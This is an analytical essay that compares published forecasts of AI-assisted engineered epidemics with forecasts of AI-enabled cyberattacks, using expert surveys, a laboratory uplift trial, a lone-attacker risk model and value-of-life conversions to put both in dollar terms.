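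In the same essay, Amodei writes that biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come soon after. He no longer thinks it is enough for companies to publish their safety procedures. He wants outside experts to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wants governments to be able to block a model that fails, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

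Anthropic would have to follow such rules too, but it sells the models Amodei calls powerful, so he has an interest in presenting them as important. AISI and Epoch AI reached broadly similar conclusions about what the model could do, so the evidence for the cyber risk does not depend on his word, but his forecast about biology has less outside support.

Cyber risk probably came first because hacking is easier to learn and to test. A model can try an exploit on a computer, see within seconds whether it worked, and try again thousands of times. A biological experiment can take days or weeks and needs physical materials and skilled people. This explains the order in which the risks appeared, but it isn't evidence of how many people each could kill.

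Holding back a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would also do less to protect against engineered pandemics than against cyberattacks. During the two months before Fable 5 came out, software companies could search their products for flaws and start fixing them. If a company held back a model that could help design a pathogen, governments could use the time to stockpile masks or improve ventilation, but nobody could vaccinate people against a virus that did not yet exist.

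## Published forecasts of epidemic and cyber losses in common units

Most epidemic forecasts are in deaths and most cyberattack forecasts are in dollars, so comparing them requires putting a dollar value on a death. At $10 million per death, the best-known forecast of human-caused epidemics is equivalent to a loss of $3 billion to more than $2 trillion a year. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how many people an average epidemic would kill. Forecasts of damage from computer worms fall near the bottom of that range.

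### Expert forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked for the same forecast assuming AI had reached various levels of skill by early 2026. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

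Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, imply a 1.5% risk in 2028.

Later forecasts do not support such a high figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed another 77 people some months after o3 had passed the test, and the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The definition in this survey was at least as broad, since it included laboratory accidents and any outbreak that cost $1 trillion. The experts in the earlier study may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would also be good at many other things.

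Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the results of a laboratory trial. Nine raised their forecast, 26 lowered it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. In the initial survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

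Williams and colleagues' experts also thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first is that AI companies keep their leading models private and hard to misuse, and the second is that the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Neither safeguard is fully in place today. Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download, and American law did not require DNA screening as of early 2026, although two senators had introduced a bill.

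### Trials of what AI adds in the laboratory

The trial that changed these forecasts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025 with the biology filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble making a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

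That is four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few for a precise result. The 95% range for the effect runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists, but it does little to show that the models made no difference.

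Forecasters had expected much higher success rates, with median predictions of 27% for the AI group and 12% for the others. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%, and may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discussed its limits in an article for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Laboratory trials could understate what AI can do, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though pictures might have helped the models diagnose failed experiments. AI companies also released four new leading models during the trial. The trial covered only beginners. Testing whether AI helps a team of experts do something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success.

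Mistakes by the AI models partly explain the result. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures suggested. However, the participants who recognised a good plan may have been more skilful, in which case better advice would have helped the others less. According to the reanalysis, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

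AI already helps beginners far more with work done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI outperformed beginners with only the internet and, on some tasks, experts. This leaves practical skill as the main obstacle, though *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results give this argument some support, because nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks within two months, five of them without AI.

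Tests of AI models mostly measure laboratory skill, which is still far from a successful attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mainly about this gap. Parry and colleagues tried to address it by asking forecasters how the results of future trials would change their forecasts. If a trial in 2026 found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecast of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of them succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Forecasters therefore think a fivefold increase in beginners' success would only about double the risk, presumably because beginners account for a small part of it.

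The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low now that newer models give better advice, and experts have already been wrong by five years or more about the virology test.

### A model of lone attackers

Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups by breaking it into parts. In simplified form, the calculation is

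expected deaths per year = people able to make a virus × share who try in a given year × chance that an attempt causes an epidemic × average deaths per epidemic

An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people, a tenth of Williams and colleagues' threshold. The model's two AI scenarios assume no new safeguards.

| | Without further AI help | AI coaches beginners | AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses |
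|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

In the coaching scenario, a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. Eleven times as many people can then make a virus, but the risk rises only sevenfold because Righetti assumes that the people who gain this ability are less likely than trained biologists to want to make one.

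The bottom row is lower than the two rows above it imply. For example, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, not 2,000. This is probably because Righetti ran many simulations with different assumptions and reported the median. Expected harm is an average, and very bad outcomes raise an average far more than a median. The 90% range for the first column is 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, in which their logarithms form a bell curve, the average is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year. The same is true of the coaching scenario. Much of the expected harm therefore comes from assumptions that Righetti considers possible but unlikely.

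Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were similar, with a yearly risk of 0.1% and 2,000 expected deaths, rising to 0.6% and 8,000 if AI coached beginners. They had read a draft containing Righetti's own estimates, which may have influenced theirs.

The share of capable people who would try is the hardest part to estimate. From past cases, Righetti infers about one attempt a year for every 100 million science graduates. Some respondents to an earlier survey gave figures up to 10,000 times as high, though Righetti suspects they misread the question. Public records probably miss some plots. They show about eight ricin cases in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

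The number of willing attackers is probably very small. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, counts fewer than a couple of dozen in history. With so few cases, she says, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge stops people. If it doesn't, AI that supplies knowledge will make less difference than the model implies. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about trained people than about beginners, so trials with beginners may measure the less important effect.

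None of these estimates is fully independent of the others, because Righetti wrote the lone-attacker model and helped write Williams and colleagues' study, the laboratory trial, the GovAI worm report and the $500 billion estimate of cybercrime. This overlap makes the methods easier to compare. Other people supplied many of the forecasts, but agreement between these sources is still weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

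### Surveys that cover many AI risks

Larger surveys give much higher probabilities, mostly because they ask about a wider range of events. In late 2025, the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. They gave "weapons & cyberattacks", another category that combines biological and cyber harms, more than a 10% chance even if governments and companies took practical precautions. That averages more than 2% a year, at least seven times Williams and colleagues' baseline for an epidemic.

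The survey defined a catastrophe as more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harms that are hard to measure, such as the collapse of democracy. A rise of just over a fifth in cybercrime losses would meet the financial threshold, even if nobody died. The researchers warn that participants may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The researchers also averaged the answers, so a few very high estimates could raise the result, whereas the epidemic forecasts are medians.

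In May and June 2026, another panel forecast far smaller disasters for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the event to be a cyberattack or an error that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure. They less often expected a transport accident or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

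Cyberattacks rank above pandemics at this threshold, but the case for ranking pandemics first is based on the worst outcomes. The panel also considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2050 at 1% if AI progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid, but the published summary does not divide those figures between pandemics, cyberattacks and other causes.

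In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, forecasters judged engineered pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The comparison did not include cyberattacks as a separate cause. The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, so it is of limited use for judging AI-assisted attacks.

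### What counts as a catastrophe

A definition such as "one million deaths or $100 billion" treats the two amounts as equally serious. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives the implied dollar value of each death.

| Source of the definition | Deaths | Money | Implied value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
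| Parry and colleagues | 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's safety framework | thousands | hundreds of billions | about $100 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest value is 20,000 times the lowest. The OpenAI figure is approximate because OpenAI's framework gives no exact numbers and counts serious injuries along with deaths. These definitions were probably meant as thresholds to catch anything very bad, whether it killed people or destroyed wealth, and not to put a price on lives.

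The definitions still affect which harm looks worse. If a catastrophe is defined as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a computer worm that causes $100 billion in losses qualifies, and so does an epidemic that kills a million people, even though the epidemic is a hundred times as bad if each death is valued at $10 million. OpenAI's threshold has the opposite effect, because an epidemic needs to kill only a few thousand people to qualify, while a cyberattack that kills nobody must cause larger losses than any on record.

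A single survey can also value deaths inconsistently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the level below catastrophic extends to one million deaths or $10 billion, which implies a value of $10,000 per death, a tenth of the value implied at the catastrophic level.

AI companies' safety policies are often vaguer than these surveys. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies. None scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Unless a company says how many deaths it considers equivalent to a billion dollars of damage, it cannot easily explain why it spends more on preventing one than the other.

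### Epidemics and worms in dollars

Righetti converts deaths into dollars at $8.75 million each, a figure from the US emergency agency FEMA. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and it reflects how much money people will give up to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's coaching scenario are equivalent to about $100 billion a year.

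Rounding to $10 million makes the comparison easier to follow. The table shows two of the yearly risks in Williams and colleagues' study multiplied by different average death tolls.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Expected yearly loss at 0.3% risk | Expected yearly loss at 1.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300 deaths, or $3 billion | 1,500 deaths, or $15 billion |
| 500,000 | 1,500 deaths, or $15 billion | 7,500 deaths, or $75 billion |
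| 2.5 million | 7,500 deaths, or $75 billion | 37,500 deaths, or $375 billion |
| 15 million | 45,000 deaths, or $450 billion | 225,000 deaths, or $2.25 trillion |

The GovAI survey on worms produced median forecasts of $10–15 billion in damage for 2026, or $33–67 billion if AI gave hackers large uplift. If every epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, worms would be more costly than epidemics, both without extra help from AI ($10–15 billion against $3 billion) and with it ($33–67 billion against $15 billion). Epidemics become more costly once their average toll reaches 220,000 to 500,000 deaths, depending on which forecasts one compares. With the updated risk of 0.2%, the upper figure rises to 750,000.

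The comparison probably overstates worm losses relative to epidemic losses, because Halstead and Righetti thought the survey's estimates of worm damage were implausibly high. It is also inexact because the worm forecasts are for 2026, the epidemic forecasts are for 2028, and they assume different advances in AI. The higher worm forecast assumes a freely available model with no safeguards, while the 1.5% epidemic forecast assumes that AI passes a test, which it has already done.

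The $10 million value also has problems. It puts the 22 million deaths from COVID-19 at about $220 trillion, roughly twice what the world produces in a year. It is an American figure, and people in poorer countries cannot pay as much to avoid risks, so it is a poor measure of what the world would pay. At $1 million per death, an epidemic would have to kill ten times as many people on average to match the worm forecast. But the lower value reflects how much money people have, and few would accept that a death matters less because the victim was poor.

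Including lost output makes much less difference. The International Monetary Fund projected $13.8 trillion in lost output from COVID-19, which works out to about $620,000 per death and would raise the epidemic figures by only about 6%.

Ordinary cybercrime rivals epidemics in dollar losses more than worms do. In 2025, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected reported losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion, about 52% more, if it was rapid. A 52% increase in the world's $500 billion of annual cybercrime losses would be $260 billion, more than twice the cost of the extra deaths in Righetti's coaching scenario.

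That calculation assumes that losses elsewhere would grow as losses reported to the FBI do. It compares rapid AI progress with slow progress rather than with no progress. Like the $500 billion total, it leaves out deaths.

Other forecasts of cyber risk have the same limitation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* measures harm only as annual economic damage. AI increased the expected damage in seven of its nine scenarios, but the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They found that experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the damage from each attack than about the chance that an attack succeeds.

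### How much depends on the largest epidemics

Since the result depends so heavily on the average death toll, it matters how often an epidemic that kills 100,000 people goes on to kill millions. Researchers often describe such sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an epidemic kills at least x people is

P(x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest toll that counts as an epidemic and α (alpha) measures how quickly large tolls become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of an epidemic. The obvious limit is the world's population, about eight billion. The table sets m at 100,000 and shows how the average changes with α.

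| α | Chance that an epidemic kills at least 10 million | Average deaths, with a limit of 8 billion | Average deaths, with a limit of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 300,000 | 290,000 |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1.2 million | 790,000 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 9.6 million | 2.4 million |

With the higher limit and a yearly risk of 1.5%, these averages correspond to expected annual losses of about $45 billion, $180 billion and $1.4 trillion. An average of 15 million deaths requires an α of about 0.65. In all these cases more than 95% of epidemics kill fewer than ten million people, but in the last row the remaining epidemics cause most of the deaths.

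Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied major epidemics over about 2,500 years and found that the distribution of deaths has an extremely heavy tail. Marani and colleagues (2021) used epidemics since 1600 and found that they fit a Pareto distribution, which is also heavy-tailed, according to *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. Righetti compared their work with other sources, including a forecasting survey, and found that most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people reduced the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore comes from epidemics larger than COVID-19 and probably larger than the 1918 influenza.

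Even the reduced averages are mostly above the point where epidemic losses exceed worm losses. Righetti counts epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, so the average for those that kill more than 100,000 should be higher. Epidemics can still rank above worms in dollar losses without the very largest pandemics, but only narrowly.

Natural epidemics may be a poor guide to deliberate ones. An attacker might choose the virus that was easiest to make, not the deadliest, and the experts in the forecasting survey thought a human-caused epidemic was far less likely to kill over 100 million people than the historical record implies. But an attacker trying to kill as many people as possible would avoid the mildest viruses, so the smallest outbreaks might be rarer. The historical record also covers both centuries without vaccines and an age of air travel. Glennerster and colleagues gave more weight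 to modern data and removed the most extreme outcomes, which lowered Marani and colleagues' average by about a third.

Cyber losses also have a heavy tail. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal records stolen in a data breach followed a similar distribution, with an α of about 0.7, the same as in the bottom row of the table. A heavy tail alone is therefore no reason to rank epidemics above cyberattacks, but unlike epidemics, even very large data breaches kill hardly anyone.

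The maximum loss from a cyberattack also appears to be lower than that from a pandemic. Halstead and Righetti's rough maximum for a worm today is $150 billion, equivalent to 15,000 deaths at $10 million each, so it would take nearly 1,500 such worms to equal the cost of COVID-19. An attack on the power grid could cost more, since the estimated 7,900 deaths in GovAI's $100 billion scenario would add $79 billion, but the total would still be less than a thousandth of the cost of the pandemic. These maximums are estimates based on past attacks, and a months-long blackout could exceed them.

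Someone can accept all of this and still rank worms first by expecting very few epidemics. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.005% or less. At risks that low, the average epidemic would have to kill at least 20 million people, nearly as many as COVID-19 did, for expected losses from epidemics to exceed the lowest worm forecast. For respondents who put the risk at 1% or more, an average of 100,000 deaths would be enough.
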